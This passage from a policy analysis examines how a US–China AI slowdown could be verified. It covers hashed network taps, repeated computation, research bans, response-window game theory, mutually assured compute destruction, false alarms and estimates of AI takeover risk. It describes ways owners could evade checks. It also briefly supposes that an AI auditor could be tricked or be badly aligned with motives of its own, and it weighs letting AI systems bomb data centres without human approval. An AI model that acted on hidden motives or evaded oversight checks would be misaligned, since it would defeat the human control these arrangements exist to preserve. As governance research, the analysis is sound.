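2. The tap turns the traffic into *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can reconstruct the data. The inspectors get the hashes and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the traffic at random and ask for the original data. If the owner has changed anything, the hashes won't match.
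4. A secure computer runs the owner's declared program again on the same inputs. The results should be the same as those that left the data centre.

A cheating owner could still train a secret model inside the data centre, but would have to send the model or its outputs out through monitored cables. This monitoring doesn't cover undeclared chips, so inspectors also need to find those.

The secure computer can be fairly small. If it repeats a share s of all the computations, an owner who slips in n forbidden ones escapes with probability

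(1 − s)ⁿ

If the secure computer has 1% of the data centre's computing power but works a tenth as efficiently, it can repeat one in a thousand of the data centre's computations. An owner who runs 1,000 forbidden computations then has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who runs 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. If the rules limit the size of each computation, a large training run needs far more than 5,000. Without such a limit, an owner could declare a whole training run to be a single computation and hope that the inspectors check a different one.

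The repeated computation has to give the same result as the original, but AI models don't always do this. Chips round numbers slightly, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a model's answer. Developers can use software to keep the order the same. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this reduces speed by about 5%, and DeepSeek reports a minimal loss, so the problem looks solvable with an acceptable slowdown.

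### Where reviewers of Plan A see gaps

Repeating a computation shows which program ran, but not whether it was allowed. A reviewer of Plan A's technical proposals had seen no method for telling whether a program was training a model, and noted that its code might disguise this. The reviewer tentatively expected that someone could find a method. One of the plan's authors replied that inspectors would have a list of approved programs and models, and would only need to check that the program was on it.

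A list of approved programs should work while companies only run existing models. Once Plan A allows new training again, somebody has to examine each new program before it joins the list, and the two governments may disagree about it. One reader expected companies to stretch the meaning of running a model until it included training. That worry is reasonable for models that keep learning while in use.

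Capping the data and compute used for each result might make it unnecessary to read any code. Such a cap would leave room for ordinary use but not for large training runs. Answering a very long request of a million *tokens*, the word fragments in which models process text, takes about two megabytes of input, while training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much. Researchers have proposed a scheme like this, but reviewers have not yet settled whether an owner could split a training run into pieces small enough to fit under the cap.

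The two governments would also have to agree on who builds the secure computer. The owner would fear that a computer built by the inspectors leaks trade secrets and private conversations, while the inspectors would have little reason to trust the results of one built by the owner. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests repeating the same check on several different kinds of machine and cutting the machines off from the outside world.

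Isolating a machine protects a model's weights much better than it protects research ideas. If a well-isolated machine leaked a thousand bits a second, leaking a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years, while leaking a page of text describing a new algorithm would take less than a minute. A government could accept such a machine if it mainly wants to protect its models, but it has good reason to hesitate if it wants to protect its research.

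*Zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, might one day solve this. An owner could prove that an approved model had produced an answer without showing anyone the model. When the same reviewer tried this on very small models, the proof took more than a million times as long as the computation. The reviewer argued that random sampling could still make the technique practical, because the owner would have to prove only about one token in a billion. The Plan A author's experts thought that the real overhead would be thousands of times higher with current methods, though better ones may be coming.

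Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange the updates that training requires. If each rack of chips could send only ten megabytes a second, a complete update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. But developers have training methods that exchange much less data. With these methods, the limit would slow training only about tenfold, by the reviewer's rough estimate. The reviewer wanted to slow it a thousandfold, which would make the declared chips no more useful to a cheat than the 0.1% of chips that might stay hidden.

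Regularly wiping the racks' memory would help by deleting any partly trained model. The first test took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Plan A suggests that a wipe might take only 43 minutes if the racks contained no permanent storage, but nobody seems to have demonstrated that yet.

### What is ready now

Satellites, sales records, whistleblower programmes and on-site auditors already exist, but the equipment for checking declared data centres is still at the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. This is a useful start, but a frontier data centre has thousands of racks, and its owner might want the system to fail.

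Cost should not be a serious obstacle to tapping a data centre's outer cables. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects these taps to add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. The cables between racks carry far more data and would be harder to tap. Cankaya thinks inspectors would probably have to phase those taps in.

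Most of the remaining work is turning tested ideas into a system that can resist attack. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* relays Amodo's own progress report, in which the algorithms have advanced well but little else has. Amodo rates four areas as not on track: security for the computer that repeats the work, reporting of the results, assurance that inspectors have installed the taps properly, and physical security and audits. Nobody has started trying to break the repeated-computation system. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, so they have a reason to emphasise what is missing, but their list is specific enough for others to check.

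A first version that covered the outer cables and ordinary use of existing models might take only one or two years, since it relies mostly on engineering. A system that could supervise new training against a hostile government would probably take longer, and Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years seems more sensible for it. Those years would only begin once governments made a serious effort, which neither government is known to have done.

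If the two governments signed an agreement before the equipment was ready, they would need simpler rules. Astral Codex Ten notes that Plan A could begin with cruder switches until its software for halting chips is ready. The governments could also turn some chips off, because inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without learning anything about its software. A complete pause is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown in which companies keep training under a limit.

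### Forbidden research

Banning research, as the MIRI draft would, means inspectors also have to find out what people are working on. Scher, who co-wrote the draft, lists 28 measures that could help. He considers three kinds of offender: a secret state project, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and individual researchers with little money but strong convictions.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. The MIRI draft, the strictest published plan, doesn't try to find such clusters, since it requires registration only for those more powerful than 16 H100s.

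Researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas matter, because many methods that look good in small tests fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods show their full benefit only at a large scale. A secret group with eight chips could collect promising ideas for years without knowing which of them would improve a frontier model. To find out, it would need more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

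Known AI companies would be easier to supervise. Governments could place permanent auditors in them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors wouldn't see the company's other secrets. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. If it were badly aligned, it might also have motives of its own.

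Companies could have at least five employees from different departments regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way, so that a single loyal manager could not vouch for everyone. Inspectors could also test the company's models periodically, because a sudden improvement without more compute would suggest a new method. Testing would catch a violation only after the research had succeeded, but it would work even if every document had been destroyed.

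The people who could help advance the frontier are few enough for inspectors to interview, and Scher expects a ban to discourage most of them. He guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, depending on how credible the enforcement was. Companies would probably comply for fear of prosecution and because investors would leave. A state project might be barely affected, because its government would protect its staff.

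These measures become less reliable as AI takes over research. Anyone with enough chips can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Reading an AI's work raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a person's email, but inspectors can do this only in declared data centres, where the owner has agreed to monitoring, not on hidden machines. Scher therefore includes measures to stop developers from building AI that can do this research and to keep existing systems of that kind from spreading.

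### When an algorithm spreads without chips

Algorithms are harder to control than chips, which smugglers have to move physically, because a researcher can send an algorithm in a message or remember it. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. OpenAI and Anthropic built on that work, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *AI 2040*. No inspector could have taken the idea back a year later, and the same would be true of a method for training powerful models on modest hardware.

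For now, frontier training needs so much compute that the danger of a government cheating with scattered phones and computers is limited. Astral Codex Ten cites an AI Futures Project estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. A government could hardly take over that many devices in secret. The largest successful training run spread across multiple sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips.

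That protection would erode if algorithms kept improving at the rate cited in the MIRI draft, where the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, around 0.1% of the same devices would be enough to reproduce today's frontier. That is still millions of machines, so individuals could not do it alone. But every hidden data centre would be about 80 times as useful with the same chips. Inspectors who had found 98.5% of the chips at the start would have to find a larger share to keep the same degree of safety.

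Plan A's rule that companies publish their methods could help inspectors notice a rival's unexplained progress, because everyone would know which methods exist. Governments could also tighten the limits on chips as soon as a more efficient method appeared. Keeping the methods secret would deny them to a covert project, but it would make it harder for inspectors to judge how dangerous a given number of hidden chips was.

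### What each kind of slowdown allows

If the two countries slow down voluntarily, without an agreement, most of the better detection methods are unavailable. Each has to rely on what the other's companies disclose, what outside evaluators report and how good the released models are. These sources can show that a company has built something, but not that it has stopped building. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators but given them less access than an ordinary employee has, and no Chinese company is known to have a similar arrangement. A model may also have been finished months before its release.

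If one country forces the other to slow down, the other has a reason to hide its work. The government applying the pressure can look for hidden work using satellites, spies and the records of chip suppliers it controls. Washington should learn more from the November rental rule, for example, about which foreign data centres serve Chinese companies. A government that restrains its own developers can send officials into their buildings, but its rival still sees only what that government chooses to show.

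An agreement adds inspectors to the methods each country can use on its own, and it can forbid each country from interfering with the other's satellites. It helps most at declared data centres, where those unilateral methods reveal the least.

| | Hidden data centres | Declared data centres | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary restraint** | Satellites and intelligence, with little help from the country concerned | Company disclosures, outside evaluators with limited access, and released models | Publications, job changes and public statements by staff |
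| **Forced slowdown** | Satellites, intelligence, and sales records from suppliers under the government's control | Full inspection by a company's own government, but only intelligence for the rival | Intelligence and defectors |
| **Negotiated cooperation** | All of the above, plus factory inspections, shared sales records and visits to suspicious sites | Inspectors and power checks now; taps and repeated computation after further work | Resident auditors, code review and interviews, with small experiments still hard to find |

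## Whether detection would come in time to matter

Discovering a secret AI project helps only if the other government can respond before the project succeeds. The *response window* is the time between the start of the cheating and the project's success, so every month inspectors take to notice the cheating leaves one month less to decide and act.

### From a defection to a restart

If China secretly resumed frontier development during a joint pause, American inspectors or spies would first have to notice something. Analysts would then have to work out what it was and whether it mattered, the president would have to choose a response, and American companies would have to resume training. A 1989 US government paper on verifying START, which Gan cites, similarly divides the problem into collecting information, judging how much any cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready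 in time.

Gan writes the condition for a timely response as

D + ℓ < T*

D is the number of months until the alarm, ℓ is the number of months from the alarm to the restart, and T* is the catch-up time, which is 12 months in his main example. An alarm in month eight would leave four months to restart. If the pause was due to end within the 12 months, the scheduled restart would protect the leader even without an alarm.

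Deciding how to respond to a violation could easily take longer than detecting it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty, but it didn't leave the treaty until 2019. It could wait that long because one more type of missile barely changed the nuclear balance, whereas a government with a 12-month window to respond to a violation of an AI slowdown would have to decide much faster.

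### How much monitoring the two governments would buy

Gan measures monitoring by how many findings a month it would produce, on average, if a country were cheating. With m findings a month, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating. With Gan's payoffs of 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating unnoticed and 1.0 for a race, cheating has no expected advantage once the chance of detection in time reaches 32%. For a 12-month window, that requires about 0.032 findings a month (0.383 / 12). The average wait for a finding would then be 31 months, but there would still be a 32% chance of one within the first 12.

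The burden of monitoring also has to be small enough for both countries to accept. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Joint restraint gives each country 1.5 more than a race, so neither would accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest workable window, 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the benefit of the agreement.

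An agreement that deters a calculating rival from cheating gives much less protection against a reckless one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a rival that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. Even the most monitoring the two countries would accept catches only 49% of cheats within 12 months. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10% would take a detection rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times what they would accept.

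### Why the window shrinks

During a joint pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries keep installing chips. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused, even though the gap between the two countries' models looks constant. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year.

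| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a value of 1.0, and from month 18.9 the agreement is worth less than that once the burden of maintaining it is counted. By month 24 the two governments could still deter each other, but they would rather race than maintain the agreement.

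A treaty that set a fixed time limit for detecting cheating would fail as the pause went on. A one-year limit would be short enough for cheating that began in the first month, but if China started cheating in month 12, it would catch up in less than nine months. Inspectors who found the project after ten months would be within the limit but too late to stop China from catching up.

The window also shrinks as the two countries become more alike. In Gan's example, China would catch up slowly on its own because copying supplies about 80% of its progress at first and fades as the gap closes. If copying supplied about 40% and China's own research made up the difference, the window would start at 7.6 months and the agreement would last only 2.5 months. If China had as much compute as the United States and did no copying, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible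 at the assumed cost of monitoring. This is awkward for negotiators because access to better chips, the concession Beijing wants most, would shorten the window.

### What would make an agreement last longer

The table gives the latest month in which the agreement is still worth having if one thing in Gan's example changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
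| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the limit comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After month 31.8, too little of the pause would remain for a cheat to catch up.

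Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. A government could therefore gain a lot by keeping its research teams together and planning the restart in advance. But a country that is ready to restart within days also looks like it is about to break the agreement.

The row on safety research is based on the assumption that the agreement requires China to do as much of it as the United States, and that inspectors verify this. Gan estimates that this requirement could cut the risk of catastrophe under joint restraint from 10% to 6.8%. Complying would then have a payoff of 2.6, which would make cheating less tempting and give both countries more to spend on monitoring. The extra months disappear if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

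### The assumptions behind the time limit

Month 18.9 isn't a forecast, because it depends on what a unit of monitoring would cost, which nobody knows. If the true cost were double Gan's figure, the agreement would never start. The finding that the window shrinks while compute grows is much more robust, since it depends on neither the payoffs nor the cost of monitoring.

The time limit also applies only if the follower could use a few months ahead to do lasting damage, for example with a cyberattack on the leader's data centres. Otherwise, in Gan's example, the overtaken leader would still finish first. Current models' hacking skills make such an attack plausible, but nobody has shown that a short lead would be enough.

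Gan also holds the American window fixed at 12 months, although growing compute would speed up a secret American project too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would make an American breakout decisive, and growing compute shortened the time needed for that progress, the agreement would fail at month 12.4.

The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in Gan's main example, because joining the race is worth 1.0 and staying behind is worth 0.6. But his simulations of AI development give a race an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk the leader would rather stay behind, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower at first. The fear that leads two governments to sign an agreement might therefore also keep them from enforcing it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement is then workable only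 until month 10.4.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A would pause AI at the level of the best human experts for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040. All of the changes in the table are much smaller than that.

The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, though, because Gan assumes the follower runs its entire national programme in secret. Under Plan A, a covert project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed, and with inspectors in the factories that stock would hardly grow. By Gan's square-root rule, if China could hide a thirtieth of the compute its open programme had used, its own research would run at about 18% of its earlier speed. Assuming China copied as quickly as before, his simple formula gives a catch-up time of 23 months instead of 12, and that time would stay roughly constant.

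The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that a Chinese project using a hidden 1.5% of China's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through AI that improves itself. Part of the difference is that a decisive advantage is a more distant goal than catching up with a paused rival. But *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of Plan A's authors, still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to at about 20%. It also cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute, twice the share in the version of the scenario where a government cheats.

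These estimates all assume that powerful AI will continue to need a lot of compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if both governments had an algorithm efficient enough to run unnoticed, the deal would hold only if each was too afraid of the system to run it, even when it suspected the other of running it. A government would have to be far more afraid to hold back in that situation than to sign the deal.

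### Restarts and trade penalties

Restarting development is the simplest response to cheating. The honest country can then race the cheat again instead of leaving it with its advantage, but it loses most of what it gained from the agreement.

Trade penalties could make cheating less attractive. In Gan's example, if a country caught cheating in time lost another 0.5 through sanctions, a 26% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, instead of 32%. The shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 months to 5.4, about as much as it does with equal safety research. Both countries have already used such measures, the United States with chips and China with minerals, and each found that the other could retaliate.

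A government can also impose penalties gradually and withdraw them if its suspicion proves wrong. But a country about to gain a decisive lead might reasonably expect to outlast any sanctions. Penalties therefore have to begin well before the response window closes, and they are more useful for making a government reconsider than for stopping a project that is nearly finished.

### Destroying the data centres

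Restarting is especially dangerous under Plan A because the two countries keep building data centres during the slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives two reasons for continuing to build. Extra compute lets companies use safer but less efficient models, and chips are easier to keep from a covert project than algorithms are.

However, a broken deal would start a much faster race. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that the racers might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they would have had without the deal. Forethought's critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, calculates that compute in the scenario grows 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would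 then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Under either estimate, if a government broke the deal in its declared data centres in the late 2030s, its rival would have days at most to respond.

Plan A's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted messages. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, so that its rival couldn't seize them. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, putting the data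 centres in third countries should allow this to happen without bloodshed or a world war. Both countries would then fall back on "cold storage", a reserve of chips in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making infrastructure vulnerable doesn't necessarily make a standoff stable. Canada, for instance, would have to accept that an American attack on its territory was part of the plan.

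Forethought doubts that a government would go through with the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops both sides from attacking. Here the same fear would stop the honest country from enforcing the deal, because if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would lose its own. The cheating country might already have copied its new model somewhere safe. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

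The reserve makes this harder for China. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but their shares of the compute in cold storage would be 80% and 8%. If Beijing punished American cheating, China's compute would fall from a little over half of America's to a tenth. Washington would improve its relative position by triggering the destruction, which a Chinese negotiator would surely notice.

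The critic who called *AI 2040* half a deal adds that the power to destroy everyone's compute could be used in other disputes. A government whose economy depended less on AI chips could use it to get ahead, and Beijing might fear that an unstable American president would use it on impulse. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, because both sides know that radar can detect missiles in flight. For AI, the trigger would be a judgment by experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves".

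Nuclear warnings are less clear than that comparison suggests. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He could wait a few minutes for radar to confirm that no missiles were coming, but no comparable check exists for a secret AI project.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives Plan A's best answer to the worry about other quarrels. It argues that neither country would lose much if the data centres were destroyed, because both would return to a balance they had agreed on. That is reasonable about military power, but much less convincing about an economy that has come to depend on the data centres. This dependence is why they would be tempting to use as leverage in a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan.

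The encrypted messages might allow penalties short of destruction, such as a government withholding them from one suspicious site for a day. Plan A would have to specify in advance when this was allowed, or each country would treat the first interruption as the start of an attack.

Forethought suggests two ways around a government's reluctance, one of which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would remove the person who might recognise a false alarm. It also contradicts the agreement Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions.

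The other option is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because compute grows, so halting chip production would also remove his time limit. Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. However, better software leaks to covert projects more easily, and the resulting models might reason in ways that people can't read. The MIRI draft avoids some of these problems by restricting both chips and research, but it gives up much more progress.

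### False alarms and doubtful evidence

In Gan's model, every finding is true and both governments know it, but real evidence would often be ambiguous. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites and did not admit the violation until 1989. Everyone could see the radar, but they disagreed about its purpose. A half-empty data centre with an unusually large power supply could cause a similar dispute.

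Under Gan's payoffs, a government does better by restarting only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is cheating. If the alarm is true, restarting yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.6. If it is false, waiting preserves the agreement and yields 2.5, while restarting provokes the innocent rival into a race and yields 1.0.

Reliable alarms are hard to achieve when cheating is rare. Suppose a rival cheats in one year out of 20, monitoring catches 32% of cheats within the year, and false alarms occur in 5% of honest years. Over 1,000 years, monitoring would raise 16 true alarms and about 48 false ones, so only a quarter of alarms would be right. For 79% of alarms to be right, false alarms would have to occur in fewer than one honest year in 200.

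If one government sensibly ignores most alarms, the other could exploit that to cheat, because a 32% chance of setting off an alarm would no longer deter it. It would be deterred only by the chance of a finding convincing enough to act on, which is lower, and such a finding would take longer to reach.

False alarms also make an agreement less valuable to a country that complies. If false alarms had a 10% chance of restarting the race, complying would be worth 2.35 in Gan's example instead of 2.5. The shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 months to 9.8, and the agreement would fail at around month eight instead of month 19. More monitoring might not help, because inspectors who look harder for cheating may also raise more false alarms.

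An agreement could reduce the danger by allowing mild measures during an investigation, such as requiring the owner of a suspicious data centre to switch it off until inspectors had finished. The shutdown would take away time that a guilty owner had hoped to use for catching up, and would set an innocent one back only a few days. This wouldn't work for a hidden site that the accused government says doesn't exist. The accuser would then have to reveal how it knew about the site, or ask its own public to accept a new race on the word of its intelligence agencies.

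## How likely each path is, and where it would lead

Few people have published a probability for a joint slowdown, and most of those who did were estimating a slightly different event. The best-known figure is the Plan A team's. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, and compares that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that the world gets such a deal and avoids catastrophe.

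### What the published estimates cover

Lifland's supplement to Plan A also reports how likely five of the plan's authors think the main alternatives are. The figures below come from *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article from a Japanese consultancy. Hamamoto used AI to help write it, so anyone who needs the exact numbers should check them against the supplement.

| What happens | Closest path | Chance of happening | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
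|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified US–China deal (Plan A) | Negotiated | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| The US sabotages Chinese AI and uses the longer lead for safety | Forced | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| The US makes its own companies slow down | Forced, US only | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| The leading company slows down by itself | Voluntary, US only | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| Near-full-speed race | None | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

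The ranges show how far the five authors disagree, though all five think a race is the most likely outcome. The range for Plan A is a little lower than in the interview, perhaps because the interview's "something like it" also covers looser deals. The last two columns are Lifland's own estimates and assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029.

Only Plan A requires China to agree to slow down, so the figures in the three rows between Plan A and the race are closer to the chance that a path starts than to the chance that it slows both countries. The threshold is also low, since a company slowdown counts if it lasts one month and a regulated one if it lasts two.

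There is no known published estimate of how likely a company pause is to happen and last a year, or of how likely one is that Chinese developers join. No known expert survey has included a question about a joint slowdown. The other available figure on coercion, Delaney's, implies a 42% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months. The 8–15% in the table is about American sabotage of China, so the two figures don't conflict.

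In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, gave a 19% chance that the US and China would be party to an AI regulation treaty by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024). The figures in October 2024 were almost the same.

The question covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A treaty that only required the two countries to report large training runs might count, though it would not slow either of them down. Since a slowdown treaty is only one kind that would count, forecasters should have put its probability below 19% by 2030. An informal deal between the two presidents would not count, even if it worked.

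The forecasts imply that if there is no treaty by 2030, the chance of one in the next five years is about 14% (11 / 81), and the chance in the five years after that is about the same. So these forecasters didn't expect treaties to become much more likely as AI became more powerful.

In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35%, 58% and 70% chance that both countries would sign such a treaty for the same three years. Countries sometimes sign treaties and never ratify them, which could explain part of the difference. But the gap is about 30 points by 2040, so the estimates probably also depend a lot on who is forecasting and how they read the wording.

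All of these treaty forecasts predate the Hugging Face break-in and the US–China dialogue, so they are a poor guide to the odds today. A newer Metaculus forecast, from June 2026, gave a 40% chance that US regulation would restrict computing capacity before 2050. If the chance were the same every year, that would mean about a 9% chance by the end of 2030.

### How much safer each plan would be

By Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from a race to Plan A would lower the overall chance of an AI takeover by 4.7 points, while moving them to American regulation would lower it by 2 points. Someone choosing between the two should therefore promote regulation only if they could raise its odds more than twice as much as Plan A's. That may well be possible, since regulation needs the consent of only one government.

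Plan A does better in these estimates mainly because it gives people more time and resources. About six years would pass between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over, compared with one year in a race. Safety researchers would have 100 billion H100-equivalent-years of compute instead of 500,000, and put in a million years of work instead of 200.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly agree about how Plan A would turn out, but not about a race. They put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 70% to 81% under Plan A, while their estimates for a race range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). By these estimates, a deal would raise the chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view but by only 15 to 26 in Greenblatt's, so Greenblatt would have reason to care more about the deal's drawbacks.

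Avoiding a takeover isn't enough for a good outcome. By Lifland's figures, even without a takeover, the future falls short of great about two times in five under Plan A and three times in five after a race. The authors' other main fear is that a president or chief executive who controls obedient superintelligent AI will use it to become a dictator.

These are guesses by people who recommend Plan A. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than sabotage, regulation at home or a race.

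### Simulated risks of racing and pausing

Gan calculates the risk of catastrophe in a model where the leader starts six months ahead. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader needs 18 months to get through this period at full speed, and three-quarters of the danger comes in roughly the last three months. Safety research makes every later stage less dangerous, and during a pause the leader moves its research compute into safety work.

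The results depend on whether the first country to finish also ends the danger from its rival's project. In one version it does. In the other, the rival remains dangerous until it finishes too.

| What the two countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger from both | Risk if the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
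| The leader alone limits research to 5% of its compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | Not given |

A 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone, because the leader is closest to the dangerous stages and makes the same safety progress either way. But a joint pause can last 24 or 36 months, whereas a leader pausing alone uses up its entire lead in 12.

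The 24-month pause gives 7% in the column where the leader can end the danger from the follower's project once it finishes, and 79% in the column where it can't. By Gan's formulas, two years of concentrated safety work reduce the danger of each later stage to about 1% of its original level for the leader, but only to about 36% for the follower, which does less safety research. After the restart, the leader finishes first, and if it can end the danger from the follower's project, the follower never goes through its most dangerous months. Nearly all of the 79% comes from the follower going through those months with much less safety knowledge than the leader.

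If the rival carries on, a race carries a 99% risk and a two-year pause lowers it to 79%. The 80% figure for a race is therefore the wrong baseline for judging the pause in this case.

Gan's example of how the first country could end the danger from its rival is a defensive intervention, which might mean using far better AI to disable the other project. Beijing would then be agreeing to a pause that is safe only if the United States can shut down Chinese AI at the end of it. China is unlikely to accept that, so a negotiated pause would need some other way to make the second project safe.

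Better safety research in the follower's country would lower the risk. If the rival carries on after a 12-month pause by the leader alone, the risk is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's normally is, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This gives the United States a reason to share safety research with China even if the two countries agree on nothing else.

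The assumption also affects how the leader should slow down on its own. If the first to finish ends all the danger, a full pause (29%) is better than a permanent limit on research (41%). If the rival carries on, the limit (86%) is better than the pause (94%). It also keeps the follower at least four and a half months from catching up with a halted leader.

The two rules that let the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage carry more risk than a race. If the follower races, Gan's monthly risk ceiling raises total risk from 80% to 97%, and his waiting period before new models may do research raises it to 87%.

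These percentages follow from an assumption, taken from an AI Futures Project example, that one country developing at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, so they aren't evidence about the real level of risk. If that figure were 25%, a race between two countries would carry a 28% risk. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months instead of 18, a two-year joint pause would leave a risk of 26% instead of 7%.

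### If the deal collapses

Data centres built during a pause would make a resumed race faster, and Gan's model shows by how much. Suppose both countries stop at the start of the dangerous period and return to full speed after y years. With research speed doubling every year, the leader's time to get through the period, in months, is

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / 2ʸ)

| Length of the pause before the deal collapses | Time to get through the dangerous period |
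|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month |

Kokotajlo estimates that the racers could have 10 to 100 times as much compute, which in this model equals 20 to 40 months of compute growth. The dangerous period would then last about three to eight months.

A small head start would matter much more in such a race. If the leader restarted in secret after a three-year pause and its rival noticed only four months later, the leader would already have finished. If the governments stopped chip production during the pause, the period would still last 18 months.

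Two of Gan's assumptions explain why a pause followed by exactly this kind of race still produces the 7% in the earlier table. He assumes that everything safety researchers learn during the pause remains useful for much more capable models. He also assumes that training a more capable model is no more dangerous when developers rush it, and a faster race spends fewer months at each dangerous level.

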